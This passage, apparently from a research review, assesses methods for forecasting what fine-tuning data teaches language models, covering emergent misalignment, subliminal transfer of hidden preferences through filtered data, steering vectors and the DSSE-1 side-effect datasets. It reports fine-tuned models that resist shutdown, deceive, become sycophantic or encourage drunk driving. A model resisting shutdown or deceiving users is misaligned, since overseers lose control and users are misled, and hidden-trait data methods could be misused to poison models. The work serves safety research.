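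Wang and colleagues also set a threshold for the preference tests that varied between models and tasks. When a forecast differed from the starting rate by less than the threshold, they counted it as a failed prediction and entered it as zero. This is a reasonable way to filter out noise, but it gives the researchers another choice that affects which forecasts look successful.

A stricter test would be to choose α and the threshold on some datasets, then forecast the rest with both fixed. Using a single α for all datasets would still assume that they all receive the same amount of training. A company that doubled the learning rate would get the same forecast unless it had a rule for converting training settings into a value of α.

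### Secure code, insecure code and ordinary instructions

The safety tests used 200 adversarial prompts, which try to trick a model into giving unsafe answers. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time before training. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned all its weights on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Forecast unsafe rate | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
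| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

MDF correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe. Its average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. It correctly ranked the two instruction datasets against each other, and did the same for the two code datasets. But it predicted that both instruction datasets would do more damage than either code dataset, and the opposite happened.

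Fine-tuning on secure code did slightly more damage than fine-tuning on insecure code. This differs from the usual finding on emergent misalignment, probably because this test measures how easily the model is tricked. Almost any fine-tuning can make a model easier to trick without making it respond maliciously when a user says they feel bored. So MDF's close forecast for insecure code is not evidence that it can predict emergent misalignment.

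If h represents what the dataset teaches, subtracting it (using a negative α) should have the opposite effect from adding it. This was true for Reagan, where adding h increased the preference and subtracting h reduced it. But for the instructions that included safety topics, subtracting h at strength 2 raised the unsafe rate to 48.00%, slightly more than adding it did. For that dataset, the forecast increase may come from disturbing the model's activations, whatever the data contain.

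### The cost of a simulation

On one A100 GPU, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B took 42 minutes for the panda data and 28 for the New York data, while MDF took under 8 minutes for each. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 took about two hours and an hour and a half, respectively, while MDF took 11 or 12 minutes. MDF therefore took between 10% and 27% as long as fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues don't say whether these times include trying several values of α, each of which requires a new set of answers.

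The method can work from very few examples. With α = 1, averaging over four of the 8,747 Reagan examples gave a forecast of 15.6%, and averaging over 256 gave 16.6%. However, all the examples in these datasets came from the biased model. In a customer's dataset where only 2% of the rows carry the preference, four random rows would usually include none that do, and averaging over all the rows would give a much weaker signal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder.

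### Why a vector can stand in for training

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* provides the best reason to expect that adding one vector could have an effect somewhat like that of thousands of training steps, at least for hidden preferences. Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction to love cats affects the teacher mainly like a vector added to its activations, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher generated learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

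The teacher's vector is the difference between the starting model's average activations on the same prompts with the instruction and with a neutral one. The student's vector is the student's activations minus the starting model's. The two vectors became more aligned as training went on. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed little alignment, with a cosine of about 0.1.

Further experiments tested whether the vectors cause the preference. Adding the student's vector to the starting model made it express the preference much more often. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of its preference. Students learned almost nothing about cats from numbers the teacher wrote with its vector removed. A teacher with the vector but no instruction still passed the preference on.

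Adding a vector changes a model's output in several ways. It might make the model mention cats more often and also make certain digits slightly more probable after certain others. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the digit patterns. During training, the student can make those digits more probable by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In another model, the vector for cats would favour different digits, which explains why the preference usually fails to transfer between models. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from Olmo 3 made number sequences written by Qwen less predictable to Olmo.

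This account can also be used to forecast which preferences a student will learn. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues steered the starting model by adding the teacher's vector and recorded how often it named the animal. They then trained a student and recorded how often it did so. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the two rates was 0.752. The steered model never named four of the animals, including giraffes and frogs, and the students didn't learn to prefer them. Steering did work for peacocks, and the student learned that preference after ten passes through the data, though not after two.

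This is better evidence for simulation than MDF's results, but the forecaster needs the teacher's instruction to calculate the vector. A company with a customer's dataset has only the teacher's output, if there was a teacher at all. MDF estimates the hidden vector by averaging activations over the data, but the average also includes everything else the examples share, such as their language, format and length. Subtracting the starting model's activations for its own responses to the same prompts, as the projection difference does, would remove much of this. It might also reduce the general disruption that seems to affect the safety forecasts.

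There is some direct evidence that the average contains the hidden preference. Wang and colleagues took 200 examples each from the New York and normal datasets, and converted the activations at several positions into probabilities for the next word. Near the start of the examples, "New York City" was about equally probable in both datasets. Later, it became more probable in the New York data, although those examples never mention the city.

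### Where a vector and a training run differ

An injected vector can also reproduce emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model before fine-tuning and reports that adding them makes the model misaligned without any fine-tuning. The misalignment rate rises with the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4%. Keeping activations out of these directions during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. The misalignment therefore depends on these directions, but a forecast based only on them could have given any rate up to 45.4%, depending on the strength chosen.

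The training recipe affects what a model learns in ways that a vector can't represent. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, LoRA passed on the animal preferences, but full fine-tuning did not in any of three models. Training with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, passed on the preference, while plain gradient descent did not, even at a similarly low loss. MDF would make the same forecast for all of these runs. Its safety tests used full fine-tuning, for which the steering-vector account has less support.

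The context in which the model later answers can matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a student's preference weakens or disappears when its system prompt differs from the one used in training. A forecaster who adds the same vector under every system prompt has no obvious way to predict this without also accounting for the original training prompts.

Training only the last few layers limits how far unsafe behaviour spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether steering depends on depth in the same way and found that it did not. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering produced the most unsafe answers at a middle layer and often had little effect near the first or last layer. Injecting a vector at a layer is therefore a poor way to predict what training that layer would do.

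A forecaster might stay closer to real training by computing a single training step. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain why this can fail for hidden preferences. They simplified the problem by freezing the student's weights and training only one added vector, so they could compare it directly with the teacher's vector Δ. The first step points approximately along FΔ rather than Δ, where the matrix F measures how strongly each direction affects the numbers the student is learning to predict.

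Suppose that Δ has two equal parts, (1, 1), and that the first direction affects the numbers 100 times as strongly as the second. The first step then points along (1, 0.01), and the student learns almost nothing about the second part. If the preference for cats depends mainly on that part, a forecast from one step will miss it. Later steps make up the difference slowly. After k steps with learning rate η, the student has recovered a fraction

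1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

of each part, where λ is the strength of that direction's effect. With ηλ = 0.5 for the first direction and 0.005 for the second, the student recovers 97% of the first part in five steps, but needs about 460 steps to recover 90% of the second.

In their experiments, the first step was poorly aligned with the teacher's vector even with a large dataset. Training for many steps recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples when the student had the teacher's full probabilities for each token. When the student had only the tokens, as in an ordinary dataset, training for many steps did worse even with tens of thousands of examples, because the later steps also amplify the randomness in which tokens the teacher sampled.

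A single gradient step may be more informative about openly bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the first step already affects broad misalignment, and that the size of the effect depends on the intent behind the data. If this holds for many datasets, a forecaster could rank them by the effect of their first steps, using very little compute, but would probably still miss number sequences that carry a hidden preference.

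Like trait directions, all these simulations require the forecaster to know which behaviour to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method without this requirement for models that have already been fine-tuned. The researchers fine-tune copies of a model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for the weight change most consistent across the copies. Amplifying that change makes the model start to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. A forecaster could adapt this last step by injecting the dataset's vector at increasing strength, letting the model talk about anything, and checking the answers for a recurring subject.

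## The case that only a training run can tell

A sceptic can accept every successful forecast described so far and still argue that forecasting is inherently limited. What a model learns depends on the dataset, the starting model, the training recipe and chance. A forecast based on the dataset alone can't account for the other three, so at best it predicts an average outcome, but a company wants to know what the one model it deploys will learn. The sceptic therefore recommends a pilot run, which means fine-tuning a model, perhaps a smaller one or on part of the data, and testing the result.

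How strong this argument is depends on how much each factor changes the outcome and whether a forecaster could account for it. A company knows its starting model and recipe before training, so a forecast can include them, but the company can't know how chance will affect the run.

### The same datasets in eight models

Domingues and colleagues provide the sceptic's best evidence about starting models. Their eight models all trained on the same 13 datasets with the same LoRA settings, and the tests of the eight misaligned behaviours left out items from the same domain as the training data. As in Liu and colleagues' measure, a rise counts as the fraction of the gap to 1 that it closes. These are the average shifts over the 13 datasets (the number before "B" gives the model's size in billions of weights):

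| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The datasets that badly misaligned Ministral had almost no effect on Qwen3.8, and a model's size is a poor predictor of where it falls in the table. On the usual eight questions, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across these models, although it had cut GPT-4.1's alignment score by more than half in Costa and Vicente's experiment.

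The result for Qwen3.8 may depend on the training method as well as the model. In 48 of its 64 layers, a mechanism other than attention moves information between tokens, and the LoRA training left that mechanism unchanged. Domingues and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the result. If they are right, full fine-tuning on the same data could have a much larger effect. Ministral's high score may partly reflect plain error rather than misalignment, because the model also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability.

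Differences between starting models can come from their original training. In the small artificial model that Askin and colleagues built, adding more misaligned examples to the original training data made misalignment spread further after fine-tuning on a hard task. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model usually can't inspect the model's original training data.

### The recipe and the length of training

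In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own responses to a set of prompts during training, and the teacher model only supplies the probability it would have given each token. A forecaster could examine the prompts and the teacher beforehand, but not the responses. Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through on-policy distillation even when the prompts were harmless, and more strongly than when students trained on the teacher's written responses.

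The right forecast can also depend on how long the company trains the model. *Emergent Misalignment: Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training*, presented at ICLR 2026, tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights at every checkpoint (a copy saved during training). With misaligned medical data, the model began to make things up early, and malicious traits appeared 18 to 22 checkpoints later. With misaligned maths data, it also made more things up, but the malicious traits never appeared.

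Even a safeguard that works early in training may fail later. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising certain internal features during fine-tuning. The method worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

Other details of the recipe seem to matter much less. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that declined smoothly, restarted partway through, or rose and fell in cycles. They were looking for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but left the model better aligned. The largest such alignment advantage was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions about harmful subjects. This suggests that forecasters need to predict how closely the model will fit the data but can ignore how it gets there, although the experiment covered only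 one model and one dataset.

### Two runs with the same settings

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with identical data and settings produce different models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on two collections of ordinary instructions, five times for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled. The largest difference was for a Llama model, which fulfilled 73% of the requests after one run and 82% after another. Part of that gap may come from randomness in the answers, because repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. But safety fell substantially for every combination of model and data, so a forecaster could have predicted the direction of the change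 with confidence.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows how many runs a careful comparison can require. The researchers trained a model three times with only the seed changed, and its accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points. This invalidated five conclusions that they had already written down. They estimate that they would need about 11 runs per setup to confirm a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2. The standard formula for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference gives the same numbers:

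n = 21σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs (4.4 points here) and δ is the difference to detect. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With only three runs, σ is itself very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Chance affected some behaviours more than others. In all three runs the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the rate of one other measured behaviour ranged from 3% to 41%. A forecaster can't assume a behaviour is stable between runs without seeing repeated runs.

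### Longer answers and a false recovery

A forecaster may also overlook a detail in the data that seems trivial. *An Emergent Mirage* describes training a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice were enough to reduce the misalignment sharply, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back. A small amount of safe data appeared to reverse the misalignment and keep it from returning.

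The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the fast recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They don't explain why length had this effect, but longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so each safe example may have provided more training than a risky one.

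Someone judging the data by its meaning would have made the same forecast for the long and short versions of the safe advice, just as they would for the same advice written as text or as code. This partly supports the sceptic, but length is easy to measure before training if the forecaster knows that it matters. The evidence also comes from one model and mainly one dataset. The length check would be worth repeating on a result from Askin and colleagues, who found that aligned data on almost any topic and task reduced misalignment to near zero.

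### What a misalignment rate leaves out

A forecast can also predict the measured outcome correctly but miss other changes in the model, because the usual measures leave out a good deal. Domingues and colleagues compared the misalignment rate on the usual eight questions with their own measurements of eight behaviours, for all 104 combinations of model and dataset. The rate tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

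A low misalignment rate on the eight questions can be misleading. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 but showed an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Models trained on one set of misaligned maths data also scored 0.00 but showed a shift of 0.31 in deception. A forecaster who predicted no misalignment from either dataset would have scored perfectly on the usual test despite these shifts.

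Other tests have gaps too. *An Emergent Mirage* also ran a standard benchmark of harmful requests on its models and found no strong sign of misalignment, because emergent misalignment mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions. Fraser and colleagues found that a Llama model fulfilled more requests for hateful content after fine-tuning, while the toxicity of what it wrote changed much less. Some of its answers technically complied but were nearly harmless, and the benchmark counts these the same as severely abusive ones.

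### How noise limits the score

Random error in the measured outcomes puts a ceiling on how well any forecast can score. Suppose that a company fine-tunes a model on many datasets. If it could repeat each run endlessly, the average misalignment rates of the datasets would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single run departs from its dataset's average by a standard deviation of 4 points. The company scores 225 answers from each model, which at a rate near 10% adds a sampling error of √(0.1 × 0.9/225), or 2 points. (All these figures are invented.)

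The variances add up to 25 + 16 + 4 = 45. A forecaster who somehow knew every dataset's average exactly would account for only the 25, so the correlation between these perfect forecasts and the measured rates would be

√(25/45) = 0.75.

Repeating the training raises this ceiling much more than collecting extra answers from the same model:

| Runs per dataset | Answers per run | Highest possible correlation |
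|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 900 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 225 | 0.91 |

The same noise affects pilot runs. If the company did one pilot run per dataset with exactly the final settings, then trained the final models afresh, the two sets of results would correlate at only 25/45, or 0.56, because both contain chance variation. The perfect forecast would do better than the pilot. The company can avoid most of this problem by deploying the model it tested. The test then also measures that run's departure from the average, and the measured rates would correlate at √(41/45), or 0.95, with the models' actual rates.

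Noise hid a relationship in the runs with different learning-rate schedules. Training loss and alignment scores had a correlation of 0.44 when Zhang and colleagues used 24 questions about harmful subjects, and 0.84 when they used 320 questions. They sampled 100 answers to each question, so sampling error was small even with 24 questions. Models from different runs apparently answered different questions badly, and these differences averaged out over the larger set. But a different set of 24 questions, from the original research on emergent misalignment, gave a correlation of 0.83, so the choice of questions matters as well as their number.

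### Effects that recur

Chance does not appear to be the main obstacle to prediction, because repeated runs give similar results. Ye and colleagues trained again on 540 datasets from a later version of their collection. Some side effects disappeared, but the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.96. If the errors in the two runs are independent and about equally large, the highest correlation a forecast could reach with one run's scores is 0.98, the square root of 0.96. This ceiling could be lower within a single behaviour, because the 540 datasets cover behaviours that may differ greatly in how common they are, and such differences raise the overall correlation. The effects that disappeared were mostly weak, with a median original score of 0.089, but the effects that survived were only slightly stronger, with a median of 0.103.

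Agreement between models supports the same conclusion. Most of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found in one small model also appeared in the five others they tried, and Liu and colleagues' measurements of how 66 values affect one another agreed closely between models trained by the same method. So noise alone can't explain why Liu and colleagues' best forecasts from activations reached a correlation of only 0.45. Those forecasts missed something that recurs across models, and a better method might capture it.

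Controlled comparisons also confirm that a dataset's responses matter a great deal. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts with aligned responses, and the shifts were near zero. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on its own answers to the questions in their training data, and it remained much safer than when it trained on the original human-written answers. This fits the reasoning behind the projection difference.

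The sceptic's strongest point is still that models differ greatly, but a forecaster can learn about those differences from earlier runs. A company that knows how Ministral and Qwen3.8 reacted to 13 datasets has good reason to forecast different results for the two models on a fourteenth. Chen and colleagues' combined forecaster uses earlier runs in a similar way. The sceptic therefore has a strong argument against forecasts made only by reading the data, but a much weaker one against forecasts that also use the model's earlier results.

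### What a pilot run can find

Pilot runs on small models take little compute. In an evolutionary search, Ye and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on about 190,000 datasets. Of the datasets that caused a side effect in this model, 82% also caused it in a model eight times larger. The share that transferred to all five other models varied with the behaviour, from 55% for encouraging drunk driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona.

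A company can use these figures to judge what to expect only if its pilot found an effect, because every dataset in the collection had already shown one in the small model. To learn how often a small model misses a problem, and so how far to trust a pilot that finds nothing, researchers would also have to train the larger model on datasets that seemed harmless in the small one and count the side effects that appear.

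The results of Domingues and colleagues suggest that a pilot model should come from the same generation as the final one. The two Gemma 3 models had almost the same average shift, and the two Qwen3 models were fairly close. A pilot on Gemma 3 would have greatly overestimated the average effect on Gemma 4, and a pilot on Qwen3 would have predicted a problem that Qwen3.8 didn't have. The details can differ even within a generation, as when sycophancy hardly changed in the smaller Gemma 3 model but rose noticeably in the larger one.

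Another risk of training on only part of the data is missing effects that appear late. In the checkpoint study, a pilot that stopped early would have shown invented medical facts but no malice. A company could treat the invented facts as a warning, but with the maths data that warning would have been false. A small random sample may also leave out the harmful rows. If 1 row in 200 is harmful, a sample of 100 rows has a 61% chance of containing none.

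A company still has to test what the model does during the pilot, rather than only watch its weights for signs of misalignment. Earlier research had reported a sudden turn in the LoRA weights as misalignment set in. *An Emergent Mirage* reports such turns too, but they didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

Detecting rare behaviour takes many answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a fraction p of answers at least once, a tester needs about 3/p answers, or 300 if it occurs 1% of the time. With 80 answers, the tester would miss that 1% behaviour 45% of the time. This matters for some of Ye and colleagues' datasets. After training on one made up of everyday questions about cooking, printers and architecture, the small model sometimes encouraged self-harm. Only 5 of the 80 test answers showed any sign of this, even though the researchers had written the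 test prompts to look for it.

The tester also has to choose the right prompts. Since misalignment spreads most readily within a task, tests for a tutoring model should include many tutoring prompts. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuned models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A model may also have changed in ways that nobody is testing for. A company that used the outdated bird names to train a model for a birdwatching app, for example, would have little reason to ask it what year it is. In Ye and colleagues' study with human readers, all 64 datasets induced at least one of the eight listed behaviours besides the intended one, and the researchers discovered this only because they ran all eight tests on every model.

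## Do readers or model internals forecast better?

The disagreement over whether a dataset's text is enough to forecast its effects is sharpest when the data looks ordinary. A good enough reader should be able to forecast the result if a dataset teaches whatever character its text implies. But if the result depends on how the starting model represents the text, a reader may find nothing that predicts it, and measurements of the model's activations should do better. Openly bad data can't settle the question because both methods can flag it. Dangerous medical advice, for example, looks bad to a reader, and the activations it produces also lie far along the model's directions for harmful traits.

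### Ordinary-looking data with known effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with unexpected side effects, too few to compare forecasting methods. Ye and colleagues released the 6,575 datasets from their automated search as DSSE-1, short for "datasets with surprising side effects". Each dataset has one of eight target behaviours: encouraging self-harm, treating drunk driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as a person from the nineteenth century, losing composure under criticism, recommending academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

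One of the drunk-driving datasets consists mostly of chatty cooking tips, with an explanation of how to carry the one when adding. None of the three language models that read the data picked drunk driving from the list of eight. After training on it, the small model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. The same reply then advised the user not to drive for 24 hours, so the model may have become confused rather than reckless, but the judge still gave it full marks for the target behaviour. The model's average score for drunk driving rose from 0.10 before training to 0.22 after, on a scale from 0 to 1.

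Ye and colleagues selected the datasets partly because their effects were hard to foresee, so a reader's accuracy on them doesn't show how well the same reader would do on ordinary customer data. The reader would probably name the effects of ordinary data more accurately. But every dataset in the collection has a side effect, so the reader never has to decide whether a dataset has one, which is the first thing a company would want to know.

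### How well researchers could read the data

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most of them PhD students, for the human study. They excluded four who failed to recognise the behaviour in a dataset that openly displayed it. The other 21 made eight predictions each, for a total of 168 across 64 datasets from the collection.

For each dataset, a participant saw ten of the roughly 150 rows, could open the rest, and then picked one of the eight behaviours. The median time was 2.6 minutes.

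Ye and colleagues planned to accept only the target behaviour as a correct answer (the strict rule). After the study, they found that each dataset induced about four of the eight behaviours on average, and they switched to accepting any of these (the lenient rule). The researchers who made the predictions scored 63% under the lenient rule, 13 percentage points better than guessing, and 21% under the strict rule, 8 points better. The 95% intervals for these advantages are about 14 points wide, so the researchers probably learned something from the text, though not much.

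The readers also rated their confidence on a six-point scale, and their more confident predictions were more accurate. For most datasets, however, they chose the level labelled "educated guess". A company could use such ratings to decide which warnings to check first, but most warnings would come with little confidence.

People and models found many of the same datasets difficult. The researchers beat guessing by 24 points when all three model readers had found the target behaviour, and by only 5 points when none had. (The paper labels these two groups inconsistently, but this is the reading that fits its other results.) The researchers also did better on datasets that looked less natural. They beat guessing by 22 points on the least natural third and by 7 points on the most natural third.

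### Always answering "resists shutdown"

Under the lenient rule, the constant answer scored 67% and the researchers scored 63%, a difference well within the uncertainty. The 67% comes from two more models that Ye and colleagues trained on each of the 64 datasets. For 43 of the datasets, both models resisted shutdown more than the starting model did.

The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because nobody had told them how common resistance to shutdown was. Under the strict rule, the constant answer would score only 12.5%, since eight of the 64 datasets target that behaviour. So the researchers could sometimes tell what was particular to a dataset, but knowing how fine-tuning generally affects this model would have helped them as much as reading the datasets did.

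Ye and colleagues believe so many datasets have this effect because fine-tuning makes the model more willing to engage with questions about its own shutdown, which the starting model often answers with disclaimers or stock refusals. Two other effects were also common in a later version of the collection, which covers 18 behaviours. Of the datasets they tested from it, 71% induced resistance to shutdown, 68% made the model endorse users' delusions, and 56% made it argue for faster AI development.

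### What language models found in the same text

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the same 64 datasets three times each, which gives 192 predictions. Its 86% under the lenient rule breaks down as follows:

| Answer | Predictions | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| The target behaviour | 110 | 110 |
| Resisting shutdown, when that was not the target | 64 | 44 |
| Another behaviour that was not the target | 18 | 12 |

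When the model missed the target and answered "resisting shutdown", it was right 69% of the time. Always giving the same answer does about as well without reading anything, so the strongest evidence for the model's reading ability is its 57% on the target alone.

This figure is hard to interpret because the model received every row, while the researchers opened the full dataset for only 35% of their predictions. If each row contains a weak, independent hint, the signal-to-noise ratio for 150 rows is √15 times, or nearly four times, the ratio for ten rows. Giving the model the same ten rows would show how much of its lead comes from seeing more data.

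The choice of datasets also largely determined how difficult the test was. Ye and colleagues picked eight datasets for each behaviour: two whose target none of three GPT-5.6 models had found, and two each whose target one, two or all three had found. This fixed the three models' average score in those first readings at 50%, whatever their ability. Sol's 57% comes from new readings with more reasoning, but its earlier answers were used in choosing the datasets.

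Larger models weren't consistently better. Ye and colleagues use price as a rough guide to model size. In order of price, the three models found the target in 44%, 45% and 61% of their first readings of the 64 datasets. Across the whole collection, the most expensive model was the most accurate on only some kinds of datasets. Reading a dataset repeatedly may help more than using a larger model. When the cheapest model read every dataset eight times, the reliability of its average result was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for one reading.

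Over the full collection, all three models missed the target for 20% of the datasets. Three independent random guessers would all miss it 67% of the time, so the text usually contained enough information for at least one model to pick the target from a list. Naming the target without a list was harder. Claude Opus 4.8 could suggest four side effects for each dataset, and its best suggestion fully matched the target for 19% of datasets, partly matched it for 37%, and at most weakly resembled it for the other 44%.

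In a sample of 540 datasets from the later version of the collection, 28% of the models' answers marked wrong named another side effect that the dataset did induce. Most of these answers named very common effects, such as resistance to shutdown and endorsing delusions. Without those two effects, the share was 9%, no better than the 12% that random wrong answers would have achieved.

### A survey before the insecure-code result

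Researchers also tried to forecast emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the discovery, quotes Owain Evans's account of a survey his group ran before releasing its paper. Participants saw a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey".

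Neither account gives the number of participants or their ratings, so the survey can't be compared with the 21% in the later study. Rating a result as surprising is also different from giving it a low probability, and even more different from choosing a wrong answer. The survey is useful mainly because it was done before the release, after which many people online said the result was obvious. It is evidence that most researchers would not have said so beforehand.

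The researchers themselves came across the effect by questioning models they had already trained. According to Jan Betley, quoted in the same commentary, they had trained the models on insecure code for an earlier project about whether models can describe their own behaviour. The models rated themselves as much less aligned with human values, so the researchers decided to check whether this was true.

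### Side effects in other models

Ye and colleagues argue that forecasting from the data alone is a reasonable goal because 72% of their datasets affected all five other models, two Llama models and three larger Qwen3 models. If side effects depended mainly on one model's internal associations, they should often disappear in other models.

The figure may be too high, because Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary training data alone raised some of the behaviours above the threshold they had used. For the later version, they also required a dataset to exceed the average effect of 40 random samples of ordinary data by three standard deviations. They don't report how many of the original datasets would affect all five models under this stricter rule. More than 90% of the datasets affected the Llama models, compared with 82% for the largest Qwen3 model, even though the search had used a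 Qwen3 model. This may be because almost any fine-tuning changes small Llama models in these ways. Training the five models on ordinary data would test this.

Some effects also failed to reappear in the same model. When Ye and colleagues trained again on the 540 datasets, 75% still raised the target behaviour above the starting model's level, and 66% passed the stricter rule. So a forecaster who correctly identified a dataset's usual effect would sometimes count as wrong after a single new training run.

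Emergent misalignment seems to depend more on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion weights, and reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of the effect. Soon after the discovery, the pseudonymous commentator Janus had similarly predicted that weaker models would show a weaker and shallower effect. Domingues and colleagues, however, found that size predicted the effect poorly among models of up to 70 billion weights.

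These results are compatible because the tests differ. Ye and colleagues counted any significant rise in a behaviour, however small. They also started from effects that a very small model had already shown, so their collection could not have included effects that require a large model.

Even a high transfer rate would not show that readers have an advantage over internal methods. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share the associations that cause a side effect, including some that no person would notice. A model reading a dataset may also use those associations to forecast its effects, which could partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the researchers.

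### Where both kinds of method had the same data

The most direct comparison comes from Wang and colleagues' test of MDF, which adds a dataset's average activation to the model's own activations. On their four datasets with hidden preferences, a keyword filter and a GPT-4o judge both scored 0%. MDF predicted that all four preferences would increase, and three did after training.

This is weaker evidence against readers than it seems. People and language models had already screened the data to remove anything related to the favourites, so another search was almost certain to find nothing. The 0% also isn't a proper forecast of the final rate, since someone who finds nothing suspicious would expect the rate to stay where it was. Treated as forecasts for Qwen3-14B, the zeros were off by an average of 36 percentage points and MDF's predictions by 41. The zeros had the smaller error only because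 the preference for New York unexpectedly collapsed.

Results from DSSE-1 suggest that better readers can find some traits of this kind. More than half of its datasets (3,454) consist of answers from a model instructed to hold a trait, after filters removed visible signs of it. In about 1,315 datasets across the whole collection, all three GPT-5.6 models missed the target. Even if all of these were in the filtered group, at least one model would have found the target in about 62% of that group. Three readers who each repeated a single answer, different from the others', could have covered at most 44%. The GPT-5.6 models chose from a list and were much newer than GPT-4o, so the zero in Wang and colleagues' test may reflect the judge and its task more than what the text contains.

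Wang and colleagues also tried adding random vectors instead of the dataset's average. These gave rates below 2% for all four preferences, lower than the untrained model's own rates, so MDF's increases don't come just from disturbing the model. A stricter control would test each preference's vector on questions about the other preferences, such as adding the panda vector and asking about political leaders. If each vector mainly raised its own preference, MDF could identify which preference a dataset will teach even when it gets the size of the effect wrong.

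Two other comparisons test activations against text embeddings rather than against a reader who can reason about the data. Sun and colleagues' results were mixed, while Liu and colleagues' clearly favoured activations. But Liu and colleagues did not ask a language model to forecast the effects. A language model that reads the definitions of two values can consider how one might lead to the other, which is not possible with a similarity score between two vectors.

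Existing comparisons show that internal methods can beat keyword searches, an older judge and simple text embeddings, but not that they can beat the readers that did best on DSSE-1.

### The main forecasts side by side

The table includes the results above and forecasts of fine-tuned behaviour from earlier sections. "Baseline" is the result of guessing or using another simple rule. The last column lists any choices researchers made after seeing the results, because such choices can make a method look better than it would be on new data.

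| Method | What it forecast | Score | Baseline | Choices made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 researchers (Ye and colleagues) | Any behaviour that a dataset induces | 63% | 50% guessing, 67% constant answer | Scoring rule |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Ye and colleagues) | Any behaviour that a dataset induces | 86% | 49% guessing, 67% constant answer | Scoring rule |
| 21 researchers (Ye and colleagues) | The target behaviour | 21% | 12.5% | None known |
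| GPT-5.6 Sol (Ye and colleagues) | The target behaviour | 57% | 12.5% | None known |
| Keyword filter and GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | Four hidden preferences | 0% | None given | None known |
| Prompted reader (Chen and colleagues) | Whether a named failure emerges | AUROC 0.653 | 0.5 guessing, 0.736 without reading | Best of 17 models |
| Combined forecaster (Chen and colleagues) | Whether a named failure emerges | AUROC 0.801 | 0.5 guessing, 0.736 without reading | None known |
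| Trait projections (Sun and colleagues) | Order of changes in 265 values | Correlation 0.741 | 0 | None known |
| Activations (Liu and colleagues) | Effects of one value on others | Correlation 0.45 | 0 guessing, 0.05 from definitions | Best of five predictors |
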